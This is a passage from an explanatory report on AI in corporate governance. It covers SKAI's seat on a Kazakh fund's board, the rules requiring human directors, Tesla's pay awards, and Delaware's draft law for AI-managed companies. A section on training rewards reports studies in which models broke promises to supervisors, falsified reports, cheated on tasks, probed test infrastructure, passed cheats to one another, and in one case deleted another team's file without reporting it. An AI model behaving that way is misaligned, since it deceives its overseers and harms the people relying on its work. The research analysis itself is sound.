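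*Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) reports that SKAI, at its first meeting, presented figures showing that the fund's purchases from Kazakh producers had risen 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge. The same account gives the previous year's total as 414 contracts with 516 producers, which looks like a mistake because there are more producers than contracts, although the mistake may not have been SKAI's. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) quotes the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI had "voted on all the items".

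Kazakhstan's financial regulator says SKAI's appointment to the board of the Samruk-Kazyna fund breaches national law. The company statute allows only a natural person (a human) to be a director. The fund replied that, under its own special law, the board consists of a chairman and members elected by the sole shareholder. Unicase Law Firm's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) argues that this provision determines who chooses the directors, not who is eligible. That is the more natural reading, and under it SKAI is not legally a director.

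Unicase also warns that if an employee signs a ballot for SKAI, which cannot sign anything itself, a court might call that delegation. Kazakh directors may not delegate their work. The problem could come up often, because the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee ballot. A director who voted against a decision could challenge it in court, as could a shareholder whose interests it harmed, but the fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. Unicase advises investors who deal with the fund to get written assurances that they will be compensated if a court cancels a decision because of SKAI.

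Official descriptions of SKAI conflict. The fund told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director, but Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists four independent directors, all human. A draft listing document for the national railway, *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis". In May 2026 the exchange announced that the board had "eight people", a total that is correct only if it includes SKAI (KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026)).

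SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held in 2025 after its election, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. The document attributes members' absences to "objective reasons" but does not explain what those were in SKAI's case. SKAI does not sit on the audit committee or the nomination and remuneration committee, which examine many questions before the board votes. The board has seven human members and decides by simple majority, so SKAI's vote can change a result only if the humans split four to three. There is no public sign that this has happened.

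By December 2026 the fund had a new head, and the president was calling for major reform (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026) reports that the overhaul follows a corruption scandal. The government had appointed SKAI partly to make the fund more transparent. The scandal does not prove that SKAI failed, because SKAI reads board papers and can find only what they contain.

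### Where the law requires a human

Section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation statute requires every director to be a natural person. A board may give its powers to a committee, but only directors can serve on the committee, so an AI cannot serve on one either.

The rule for officers, such as the chief executive, is looser. Section 142 leaves their titles and duties to the bylaws or the board and does not require them to be human. But it calls an officeholder a "person", which in Delaware's code generally includes companies but not software. An AI therefore probably cannot be an officer, but a company that supplies an AI might be. A board could also give a human the title and let an AI do all the work except certifying a listed company's financial reports. Delaware is therefore stricter about directors, who may meet only a few times a year, than about the executives who run the company every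 day, whose job an AI manager would do.

Since 2008, Britain has required every company to have at least one human director, though the others can be companies. Parliament voted in 2015 to ban most of these corporate directors, but the ban had not taken effect a decade later. An AI could therefore make all the decisions of a company that sits on a British board. That company would need its own human director if it were British, but perhaps not if it came from a country with looser rules.

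France allows companies to serve as directors, but each must name a human as its permanent representative. The representative has the same duties and liabilities as a director serving in their own name. Kazakhstan's domestic law does not allow corporate directors, but the Astana International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own commercial law, does. An arrangement like France's for AI would require a named human to answer for each system's votes. Few people would accept that job unless they could overrule the system.

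### Someone to sue, disqualify and question

Spasevski and Drpljanin, in *Corporate Governance at the Edge of the Machine*, trace these rules to the premise that those with authority over a company must be identifiable, so that others can hold them responsible. The rules do not test ability. In Britain, a 16-year-old can be a director, but an AI system cannot, even if it passes every professional exam.

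The weakest reason for requiring a human director is that an AI owns nothing and so cannot pay damages. Human directors seldom pay damages themselves, because insurance and exemptions in company charters protect them. A law could just as easily require insurance for an AI director.

Disqualification is harder to replace. The ban on Star's former chief executive protected other companies from him and warned other executives. A court could ban an AI model, but the developer might release a nearly identical one under a new name. If 500 boards used the same model, a ban would remove a director from all of them at once, so a judge might hesitate to impose it.

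Courts also need to question whoever made a decision. A human director has to testify under oath, and lawyers can compare the testimony with emails and minutes. An AI can answer questions indefinitely, but its explanation may not describe what produced its vote. Investigators could, however, give the system the same board papers with one fact changed and see whether it votes differently, which is impossible with a human. For that, the company would have to keep the exact version of the model, its instructions and everything it had read.

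### The case for artificial directors

*Artificial Fiduciaries* (Zhaoyi Li, 2024) argues for changing the law so that AI systems can serve as independent directors. A *fiduciary* is someone with a legal duty to put another's interests first, as directors must for their company. In *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, a review of the article, Heminway (2026) places the proposed role somewhere "between a human fiduciary and a tool". Under Li's proposal, AI directors would always be a minority on the board. The law would set a minimum number of human directors, fix the AI directors' terms and voting rights, and let shareholders take legal action against the AI directors.

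Li mainly argues that human independent directors are often not very independent. They may owe their seats to the chief executive, or avoid arguments to keep a well-paid job. An AI has no fees to protect and no friends on the board. It can also read every page of the board papers, and its work need not vary as much in quality between boards.

But somebody chooses the AI and writes its instructions. Li accepts that the people who program and hire it would have to be impartial, and this may be as hard to guarantee as the impartiality of a human director. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people would set SKAI's prompts and that the public would never learn the wording. SKAI also runs on a computer owned by a company that the fund controls. A human director who depended on the fund that much would probably not be considered independent.

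Keeping AI directors in the minority offers limited protection, because they can still decide votes if they vote together. Suppose a nine-member board includes three copies of one model that always vote the same way. They need the votes of only two of the six humans to reach a majority of five, so they can win even if the other four oppose them. Limiting each board to one AI director, or requiring each AI director to come from a different developer, would reduce this problem.

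Li also considers the risk that human directors will defer too much to the AI, and that courts will protect its decisions under the business judgment rule without being able to examine its reasoning. She suggests technologies and practices to reduce these and other risks. Heminway is not persuaded that boards should start recruiting AI colleagues, and says many questions remain unanswered. She also asks how much Li's proposal differs from what directors already do when they rely on public AI tools not adapted for the purpose.

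### A human board that always agrees with its AI

The natural-person rule has a gap, as Heminway's question shows. If five human directors adopt every recommendation an AI manager makes, the board satisfies section 141(b), although the AI has in effect made all the decisions. Spasevski and Drpljanin say that a system stops being a mere tool when, among other things, people defer to it or it determines which options they see.

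An AI can influence a board without holding a seat. Birchall writes that directors and executives at Lloyds, a large British bank, reportedly use an AI agent to plan agendas and analyse issues before high-level meetings. Such an agent can influence which questions the board discusses. Some boards have also reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, according to Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers board meetings. If a board splits four to four and then follows the AI's suggestion, the AI has more influence on that decision than SKAI can have when the human directors agree.

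Directors' duty to use independent judgment partly limits what they can delegate to AI. In allAfrica's *AI Has Arrived in South Africa's Boardrooms* (2026), the South African company-law researcher Rehana Cassim argues that directors should be allowed to delegate to systems that do administrative work, and perhaps to systems that give advice, but not to systems that act on their own. Under that rule, an AI manager would be unlawful even if the board supervised it closely.

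A duty of independent judgment would be difficult to enforce by counting votes. A board that accepts 98 of an AI's 100 recommendations may have studied all of them or none. Directors could write down their own view before they see the AI's, which would show how often the AI changed their minds. An outside auditor could also slip a few recommendations with serious errors into the board papers and withdraw them before they took effect. If the directors approved all of these, shareholders would have good reason to doubt that they were reviewing the AI's recommendations.

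### Could the AI or its supplier be a shadow director?

British law has long dealt with people who control a board without sitting on it. A *shadow director* is a person whose directions or instructions the directors are accustomed to follow, and who can owe a director's duties and face disqualification. In *Deverell* (2001) the Court of Appeal held that advice can count as a direction, and that a person can be a shadow director without having complete control over the board. An AI whose advice the board always follows seems to fit this description, but it cannot be a shadow director because it is not a person.

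The AI's supplier can be a shadow director, because the law counts a company as a person. But a supplier that sells the same model to thousands of customers doesn't normally know what the model has recommended to any one board. The law also exempts those who only give advice in a professional capacity, and a supplier might claim that exemption. Shareholders would have a stronger case if the supplier had set the AI manager's goals for that particular company, kept adjusting them, and knew that the directors always complied.

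The shadow director doctrine would probably be most useful against a person who controls the AI's instructions. Suppose a founder with 15% of the shares leaves the board but still writes the AI manager's instructions, and the directors approve whatever the AI proposes. The founder is directing the board through the software. A British court could plausibly treat the founder as a shadow director if shareholders could prove who wrote the instructions.

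Delaware has no equivalent statute. Its courts impose duties on controlling shareholders, but a 2025 law limits that term to shareholders who have a majority of the votes, the right to elect most of the board, or at least a third of the votes together with power over management. Neither the founder with 15% nor a supplier with no shares would qualify. Shareholders could still accuse either of knowingly helping the directors breach their duties. They would first have to show a breach, which would be hard if the directors had honestly believed the AI's advice was good.

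## Tesla: pay as a means of aligning a chief executive, and what could replace it for an AI

Owners who cannot judge a manager's decisions one by one can try to align the manager's goals with their own. The usual method is pay that rises with the company's results. The carmaker Tesla has twice offered its chief executive, Elon Musk, an unusually large award of this kind, each time up to 12% of its shares. Shareholders voted on these awards three times and approved them each time. A court cancelled the first award, but a higher court restored it.

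### The 2018 award

At the start of 2018 Tesla was losing money and was worth about $59 billion. Its board offered Musk no salary, only options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. They came in 12 portions, each covering 1% of the company (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s 2018 Pay Package*). To earn a portion, Musk had to bring Tesla's market value to a set level and meet a goal for revenue or profit. The market value levels rose in steps from $100 billion to $650 billion. Tesla had reached every goal by early 2023.

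Shareholders other than Musk and his brother had approved the award with 73% of their votes. An investor with nine shares sued anyway, and in January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled it. She held that Musk controlled Tesla in this transaction and had failed to show that a package worth up to about $56 billion was fair, as O’Connell (2025), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk’s Tesla Compensation Package*, explains. The directors who negotiated with Musk had close ties to him, and Tesla had told shareholders that they were independent. (Musk held 21.9% of the shares. Under Delaware's 2025 law, that would be too little to make him a controlling shareholder.)

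McCormick also asked what the award had bought. Musk's existing shares already gave him a strong reason to make Tesla more valuable. Each $50 billion step was worth

$$21.9\% \times \$50 \text{ billion} \approx \$11 \text{ billion}$$

to him without any award. The contract did not require him to spend a minimum amount of time at Tesla either, although he was also running SpaceX.

Tesla put the award to shareholders again in June 2024, and about 72% of the votes other than Musk's were in favour. The vote came too late to affect how hard he worked between 2018 and 2023, so it could at most reassure him and future executives that Tesla keeps its promises. McCormick ruled in December that a vote held after the trial could not reinstate the award.

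The Delaware Supreme Court reversed her in December 2025, but only on the remedy. Cancelling the whole award left Musk "uncompensated for his time and efforts over a period of six years", as quoted in *In re Tesla Inc. Derivative Action* (2025) by WLF, which had filed a brief on his side. The court awarded the plaintiff $1 in damages, according to Bell, Kristy and Grasso's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*. The judges disagreed about whether anyone had done wrong. They left open whether the award was fair and whether the second vote had ratified it, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025). Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point* estimates that the options were by then worth more than $100 billion.

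So nobody knows whether 73% of shareholders can bind the rest to an award of this kind when the board has misinformed them. It is also unclear whether the award caused Tesla's success. Tesla (2025) points out that its revenue rose from $11.8 billion to $92.7 billion and its deliveries from about 103,000 cars a year to 1.79 million, but we can't observe how the company would have done if its chief executive had held only his 21.9% stake, without the award.

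### The 2025 award and the votes on it

On 6 November 2025 shareholders approved a much larger award. It again has 12 portions, each worth about 1% of the company. The market-value goals start at $2 trillion, roughly twice Tesla's value at the time, and end at $8.5 trillion. Each portion also requires meeting an operating goal, such as delivering a million robots, putting a million robotaxis on the road or raising a measure of yearly profit from $13 billion to $400 billion, according to Meridian (2025), which advises boards on pay. Tesla has issued about 423.7 million shares for the award, which vest between 2033 and 2035 if Musk earns them.

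Some of the operating goals are much easier than others. One is to deliver a total of 20 million vehicles, of which Tesla had already delivered about 8 million. According to a press interview that Tesla filed with the SEC, the rest would take sales of only 1.2 million a year through 2035. That is a third fewer than Tesla sold in 2024.

The value of the award depends on when and how one measures it. Tesla's September 2025 filing put it at $87.8 billion, but the eventual accounting value was $132.3 billion, probably largely because the share price had risen by the day of the vote. If Musk earned the whole award, it would be worth about $1 trillion. EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts CEO Elon Musk's 2025 Stock Awards at $158.36 Billion* (2026) explains that the total in the headline also includes a $26 billion interim award, which later became void. Musk received no cash and no unlocked shares in 2025.

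More than 75% of the votes cast were in favour, although ISS and Glass Lewis had both recommended voting against. Musk, with about 15% of the shares, could vote this time. If holders of three-quarters of all shares voted, his would have been a fifth of the total, and support among everyone else would have been

$$\frac{75\% - 20\%}{80\%} \approx 69\%$$

A clear majority of the other votes was therefore probably in favour too. It is harder to say how freely those shareholders chose. The board wrote to them that "we could not risk losing the best leader in the industry", implying that Musk might leave if they voted against the award. Musk had said that he wanted about 25% of the votes before he built up AI and robotics at Tesla. An award paid in shares moves him towards that level, so pay meant to align his interests with those of the other owners also makes him harder to remove.

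On 3 December 2026, Tesla's shareholders gave advisory approval to the company's 2025 executive pay and re-elected Musk to the board for three years, according to 金融界's *特斯拉股东批准2025年高管薪酬咨询性议案* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site. Tesla's chair told the meeting that talks on a merger with SpaceX had not yet produced a deal. A merger would raise Tesla's market value without making the company better run, so anyone who ties pay to market value has to decide in advance how to treat one. *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in September the SEC also cleared a Tesla programme like Exxon's, under which individuals' shares vote automatically with the board.

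### How much of the result should a manager get?

The economics of such contracts starts from a simple formula:

$$\text{pay} = s + b \times \text{measured result}$$

Here $s$ is a fixed salary and $b$ is the manager's share of the result. The measured result is the sum of useful work, gaming and luck. Gaming means anything that raises the measure without helping the company, such as booking next year's sales early.

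Let $e$ be the amount of work and $g$ the amount of gaming. Work costs the manager $e^2/2$ in effort, and gaming costs $kg^2/2$, where a small $k$ means that gaming is easy. Each unit of either one raises pay by $b$, so the manager chooses $e = b$ and $g = b/k$. A larger share therefore produces more of both. It also exposes the manager to more luck, and a manager who dislikes risk wants extra pay for that, equal to $r\sigma^2b^2/2$, where $r$ is the dislike of risk and $\sigma^2$ the variance of luck. Subtracting all these costs from the value of the work gives

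$$b - \frac{b^2}{2} - \frac{b^2}{2k} - \frac{r\sigma^2 b^2}{2}$$

which is largest when

$$b = \frac{1}{1 + 1/k + r\sigma^2}$$

With no risk and no gaming, the best share is 1, and the manager should in effect own the business. If $r\sigma^2$ is 1 and gaming is impossible, the best share falls to a half. If $r\sigma^2$ is still 1 but gaming is possible and half as hard as work, it falls to a quarter.

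Options can also reward a manager for taking risks that are bad for shareholders, because they gain value when the share price rises but lose nothing more once it is below the purchase price. Suppose a manager has options to buy 1% of a company at today's price. A safe project would add $1 billion to the company's value, and a gamble would be equally likely to add or destroy $3 billion. The safe project is better for shareholders, since the gamble is worth nothing to them on average. But the manager would make $10 million from the safe project and an average of $15 million from the gamble.

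Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy measured the actual share in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (1990). Across large American companies, a chief executive's wealth changed by about $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. At that rate, an executive who wasted $10 million of the company's money on a headquarters would lose only $32,500. Jensen and Murphy thought this was far too little. Joseph Haubrich showed in 1994 that such small shares could be right if executives dislike risk enough, which fits the formula above. Musk's 21.9% came to $219 per $1,000 before he received any options.

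Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) why even a manager who never cheats can respond badly to strong incentives. In their example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends more time on what the test covers and less on curiosity or clear thinking, which are hard to score. When one important task is measurable and another is not, it may be best to pay a flat salary. Tesla's awards to Musk reward market value, profit and output, but do much less to reward safety or building a company that can run without him.

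### Who really sets the pay?

Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argued in *Pay without Performance* (2004) that boards often don't design pay contracts for shareholders, as this theory assumes. Directors owe their seats and their comfort partly to the chief executive, so powerful managers largely set their own pay. The main limit is the outrage that an extreme package would cause, which gives companies a reason to disguise it. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had found support for this argument in 2001. Oil executives' pay rose with the world oil price, which no executive controls, and across companies such pay for luck was weaker where a large shareholder sat on the board.

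Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier offered a different explanation in 2008. The pay of American chief executives grew about sixfold between 1980 and 2003, and so did the value of large companies. If a slightly better executive adds a small percentage to profits, companies will pay more for that executive as they grow, even if every board bargains hard. McCormick's findings about how Tesla's directors negotiated in 2018 fit Bebchuk and Fried better. The 2025 award fits both accounts, because a manager the board believes is irreplaceable would have bargaining power even if the board were completely independent.

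Governments introduced say-on-pay votes partly to counter this power. Britain has required them since 2002, and Fabrizio Ferri and David Maber's *Say on Pay Votes and CEO Compensation* (2013) found no clear fall in the level of pay there. But pay became more sensitive to poor performance, and companies removed terms that investors disliked, such as long notice periods that made it expensive to dismiss a failing executive. In the United States, Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe applied their close-vote method to shareholder proposals for say on pay. They estimated that adopting it raised a company's market value by about 5%, with little effect on how much executives earned. The 5% is uncertain because managers can influence close votes, a problem that also affects the earlier close-vote study.

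Shareholders therefore seem able to remove the worst terms from a pay contract, but much less able to reduce the amount. Tesla's shareholders had more power than an advisory vote gives, since they could have blocked either award, and they still approved both.

### What takes the place of pay

An AI manager need not want money, fear dismissal or own shares. Its closest equivalent to a pay contract is the *reward* in its training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The company that uses the model then gives it instructions, which resemble a job description.

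Pay gives a reason to act to someone who already has wishes of their own, whereas reward in training shapes what an AI tends to do in the first place. This could be a great advantage for owners, because they would not have to compensate the AI for bearing risk, and the risk term would drop out of the formula. Work would still have a cost, in computing instead of effort, and the gaming term would remain. If gaming were half as costly as work, the best weight on the measured result would still be only a third.

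*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares employment contracts with AI reward functions. No employment contract covers every situation, because nobody can foresee them all or afford to write them down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, with a vase in its path. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase, because the worker knows what the employer would want and what a court or a colleague would think. The robot's reward does not account for the vase, so the robot knocks it over. The paper concludes that AI systems need some equivalent of the norms and laws that fill gaps in human contracts, and that better reward functions alone will not be enough.

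Current language models have learned much about such norms from human writing, and would usually avoid breaking the vase if asked to carry boxes. In 2026, the more pressing question is whether training with rewards teaches them to do what people want or whatever earns a high score from the grader.

### Models that work for the grader

These two motives are hard to tell apart, because a model that seeks high scores behaves well whenever good behaviour scores well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They made two copies of each of several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained one copy on invented news articles, memos and papers in which the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while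 OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences swapped.

Each copy then received a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
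| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In a second test, which gave the models a reason to falsify regulatory reports, the late version's behaviour again depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). The method also gave the right answer on simple coding tasks for models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please users, graders or leadership.

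The late version was honest 91% of the time when it believed that honesty scored well, so an ordinary test might have found little wrong with it. Shareholders can read an executive's contract to see what it pays for, but they have no similar way to check what a model believes about its grader. The study's main limit is that OpenAI did not release these versions, and safety training might have changed the result. Højmark and colleagues doubt that such training reliably removes the tendency, because a model can learn to please the safety graders as well.

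Released models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security start-up Gray Swan in December 2026, measures this across 25 ordinary tasks for AI agents. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was using and did not report it. The estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

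A rate of 0.8% is low, and probably lower than that of many human employees. But an AI manager might carry out a million tasks a year. If one in a hundred of those tasks offered the same kind of opportunity to cheat as Gray Swan's tests, it would cheat 80 times a year, and the worst of those cases would matter more than the average one.

Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models security puzzles with and without a ban on cheating. The strictest wording, which threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under it. Some cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure, much as a manager may find a new loophole when a contract closes the old one.

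An AI manager would probably consist of many agents working together, and cheating can spread between them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents went on to cheat. Most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, so an auditor who caught one bad decision would also have to keep the other agents from learning the method.

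Boards often defer an executive's pay to discourage short-term tricks, as Tesla did by delaying Musk's shares until at least 2033. This may not work on AI. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, published in August 2026, describes a model that learned to seek reward by harmful means within each task but showed no sign of seeking it beyond the task. Deferral would have to happen in training, with the grader scoring a decision only after its results were known. That is impractical for a ten-year investment, so the grader would have to rely on forecasts, and a model could learn to make decisions that merely look good in forecasts.

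### Who sets an AI manager's reward?

At present, the developer sets the incentives that shape an AI executive. It trains one model for thousands of customers, using graders that it designs and mostly keeps secret, before any of those customers' shareholders are involved. A company's board can write the model's instructions and may be able to pay for further training on the company's own goals. Shareholders would still have an executive whose character another company formed, using incentives they have never seen.

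The developer does want money, so a board could link its fee to the company's results. The problems of executive pay would then apply to the developer. A developer that earned 1% of any rise in profits would gain from training its model to raise measured profits, including by means the measure didn't account for. If the company could no longer operate without the model, the developer would also have the bargaining power that Musk has.

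A "say on reward" vote would copy say on pay, and shareholders could ask for one through a proposal. "Maximise long-term value" would be too vague to vote on, because it leaves every difficult choice to whoever designs the grader. A useful resolution would have to settle at least these points:

| Question | Tesla's 2025 award | An AI manager's reward |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success? | Market value, profit, vehicles, robots | The measures in any company-specific training, and their weights |
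| When does someone judge it? | Over ten years | How long the grader waits after a decision |
| Who judges it? | The board | A grader that neither the AI nor its developer can influence |
| What may success not excuse? | Breaking the law | Listed limits that no score can outweigh, such as deceiving the board |
| What needs a new vote? | A new award | A change to the measures, the limits or the basic instructions |

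Publishing all this could let a later model learn exactly what the grader checks and what it misses, a risk that a human pay contract does not carry. Højmark and colleagues changed models' behaviour with documents about what a grader rewards, and a detailed proxy statement would be such a document. Shareholders might do better to vote on the measures and limits, and leave the test cases to an outside auditor who keeps them private. Gray Swan keeps its own test items private for a similar reason.

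Even a well-written resolution could soon be out of date. Gray Swan's tracker lists reports on five models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026, while most companies hold one shareholders' meeting a year. Shareholders could not approve each model before the company used it, but they could approve a standard that every replacement must meet, such as a maximum rate of cheating in the auditor's tests, and require the board to keep the old model until the new one has passed.

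## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by an AI

Delaware requires the directors of a corporation to be human, but this rule doesn't affect a company that has no board. In June 2026 a state committee that had been studying AI in business proposed a bill for such a company. The draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would create the *Artificial Intelligence Company* (AIC), which would have a single owner and an AI agent as its manager. The company would hold no votes, but its owner would have direct powers over the manager that shareholders of a listed company lack.

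### One owner, one AI agent and no board

The draft defines an AI agent as software that decides and acts to pursue set goals "without routine human supervision". The owner, called the *member*, chooses the agent. The company's founding certificate must name the member, disclose that an AI manages the business, and describe the company's purpose in reasonable detail. The company can make contracts, own property and sue within that purpose, but it may not be a bank.

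The member and the company also have an operating agreement, which must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training. The member may change any of these at any time, and has to amend the agreement only if the change makes the summary wrong. The draft has no clause on dismissing an agent, but the member has little need for such a clause because they can choose and rebuild the agent.

A member who distrusts AI agents cannot take over permanently. If the company has no agent, the member must name a new one within 30 days and run the business in the meantime. After 30 days without an agent, a creditor or the state can ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the company. It is unclear whether a member could keep the right to approve large decisions, such as borrowing $50 million. The agent has to follow the operating agreement, but the agreement cannot change the rule that the agent manages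 the business.

The member's powers look generous next to those of an ordinary shareholder:

| | Shareholder of a listed Delaware corporation | Member of an AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing who manages | Votes on directors, who appoint the chief executive | Chooses the AI agent |
| Reading records | Mainly minutes and board papers | Any record the company keeps, including a signed record of each of the agent's actions |
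| Suing on the company's behalf | Must first ask the board or show that asking is useless | Decides alone |
| Selling | Any number of shares | The whole company, to one eligible buyer |
| Closing the company | Votes if the board proposes it | Decides alone |

The power to retrain gives the member less control if it rents its model from a developer, because the developer has already decided most of what the model is like. The member also has to know what to change, and a log of every action helps only if someone can read it all.

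### When the member has to pay

Like a shareholder, the member does not owe the company's debts merely because it owns the company. If the AIC had adequate capital at the time, nobody can also hold the member liable by arguing that the company was only its instrument or agent. This protection does not cover a member that used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or one that let the company do business it knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

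Proving that someone "should have known" is much easier than proving bad faith, which shareholders must show in an oversight suit against directors. A member could reduce the risk of liability by describing the company's purpose as broadly as the state would accept.

To have adequate capital, an AIC must, among other things, be able to pay its debts on time and have assets that exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount, which the Secretary of State decides. The member must add money whenever the company needs it to stay at that level, and creditors may enforce this duty. Suppose an AIC has $6 million of assets, $1 million of debts and a required minimum of $1 million. Its agent causes an accident, and a court awards the victims $20 million. The company now needs more than $22 million of assets, so the member would have to add

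$$\$20\text{m} + \$1\text{m} + \$1\text{m} - \$6\text{m} = \$16\text{m}$$

Read literally, the duty to add capital makes the member pay for most of the accident. That is hard to reconcile with another clause, which protects the member from liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court might well follow that clause instead, because protecting owners is a main purpose of the plan. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware, a local news organisation, that the member's liability shield works as it does for any limited liability company (LLC). Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the shield too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). If courts enforced the duty to add capital as written, the shield would be less generous than an LLC's.

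The member also owes the company duties of loyalty and care. But only the member can sue in the company's name, so normally no one else can enforce those duties.

### The trial and the bill's progress

At first, AICs would exist only in a supervised 30-month trial, or *regulatory sandbox*. A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would choose the participants. Each applicant must be a Delaware entity, so an individual could not own an AIC during the trial, although the draft's permanent rules allow it. Applicants must show that they can shut the agent down. They may ask for exemptions from particular state laws, but the agency in charge of each law can refuse. Criminal and consumer-protection law would still apply.

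Each test could last up to 24 months. The AIC would have to tell its business partners that the test is temporary and that Delaware does not endorse it. The draft requires these partners to be entities too, which apparently rules out selling to individual consumers. The Secretary of State could order an AIC to dissolve if there were reasonable grounds to believe that its owner was breaking the rules or harming Delaware's residents. The owner could appeal to the committee but not to a court.

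The draft would exempt records that participants give the state from freedom-of-information requests, which Quinn (2026) highlights in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. The committee would have to publish a final report, but the report would not have to describe individual companies.

No legislator had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026, according to Quinn. The legislature returns in January 2027, according to Fasken's *AI in the Boardroom E5* (2026). The bill needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it would tax each AIC $1,000 a year. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it. In October James Comer, who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan. Comer warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on what states do with AI.

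Delaware would gain financially if the idea caught on. Taxes and fees on companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the Secretary of State, told a June meeting that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit" to that revenue. She wants to make AICs permanent if the tests go well, and she would chair the committee that judges those tests.

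### A listed parent with 200 AICs

If an AIC's member is a company with shareholders, they keep their votes in that company, but they stand one level further from the AI agent. Suppose Delaware makes AICs permanent and a listed delivery company moves its business into 200 of them, one for each city. It would not normally need a shareholder vote to move a business into subsidiaries that it wholly owns. The parent still has a board of nine humans, as the law requires. If they meet eight times a year for six hours and discuss nothing except the AICs, each one gets

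$$\frac{8 \times 6 \times 60}{200} \approx 14 \text{ minutes}$$

of the board's time a year.

A shareholder who objects to what the agent in Denver is doing can write to the parent, vote against its directors at the next annual meeting, or sell the parent's shares. All three are aimed at the whole group. The parent could retrain the Denver agent in an afternoon, but the parent's shareholders cannot make it do so. The right to read the Denver log belongs to the parent, not its shareholders, and only the parent may sue in the Denver company's name if somebody cheats it. For a saver with an index fund, any instruction to the agent would depend on the fund, its manager, and the parent's directors and executives.

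The executives might hand that last job to software too. The draft provides for a *member representative*, a human who acts for the member, but nothing stops this person from doing whatever another AI recommends. The draft also bars one AIC from owning another, so each AIC must have some other kind of direct owner. But it does not clearly prevent an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that owns a second AIC.

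Shareholders who did have a say might not use it to restrain the agents. Suppose the parent puts $5 million into each AIC, and every agent finds a practice that adds $1 million a year to profit but has a 1% chance each year of doing $300 million of damage to outsiders. If the liability shield holds, the parent can lose only its $5 million in each company, so its expected gain is

$$200 \times (\$1\text{m} - 1\% \times \$5\text{m}) = \$190\text{m a year}$$

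while outsiders can expect to lose

$$200 \times 1\% \times (\$300\text{m} - \$5\text{m}) = \$590\text{m a year}$$

A court could decide that $5 million was too little capital for such a risky business. But it would do so after the damage, and until then perhaps only the agents would have known about the risk. If the parent had to add capital after every accident, each AIC's practice would cost it an average of $2 million a year, giving it good reason to look for such risks and stop them. The conflict between the two clauses is therefore worth resolving before anyone votes on the bill.

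### Companies with no owner

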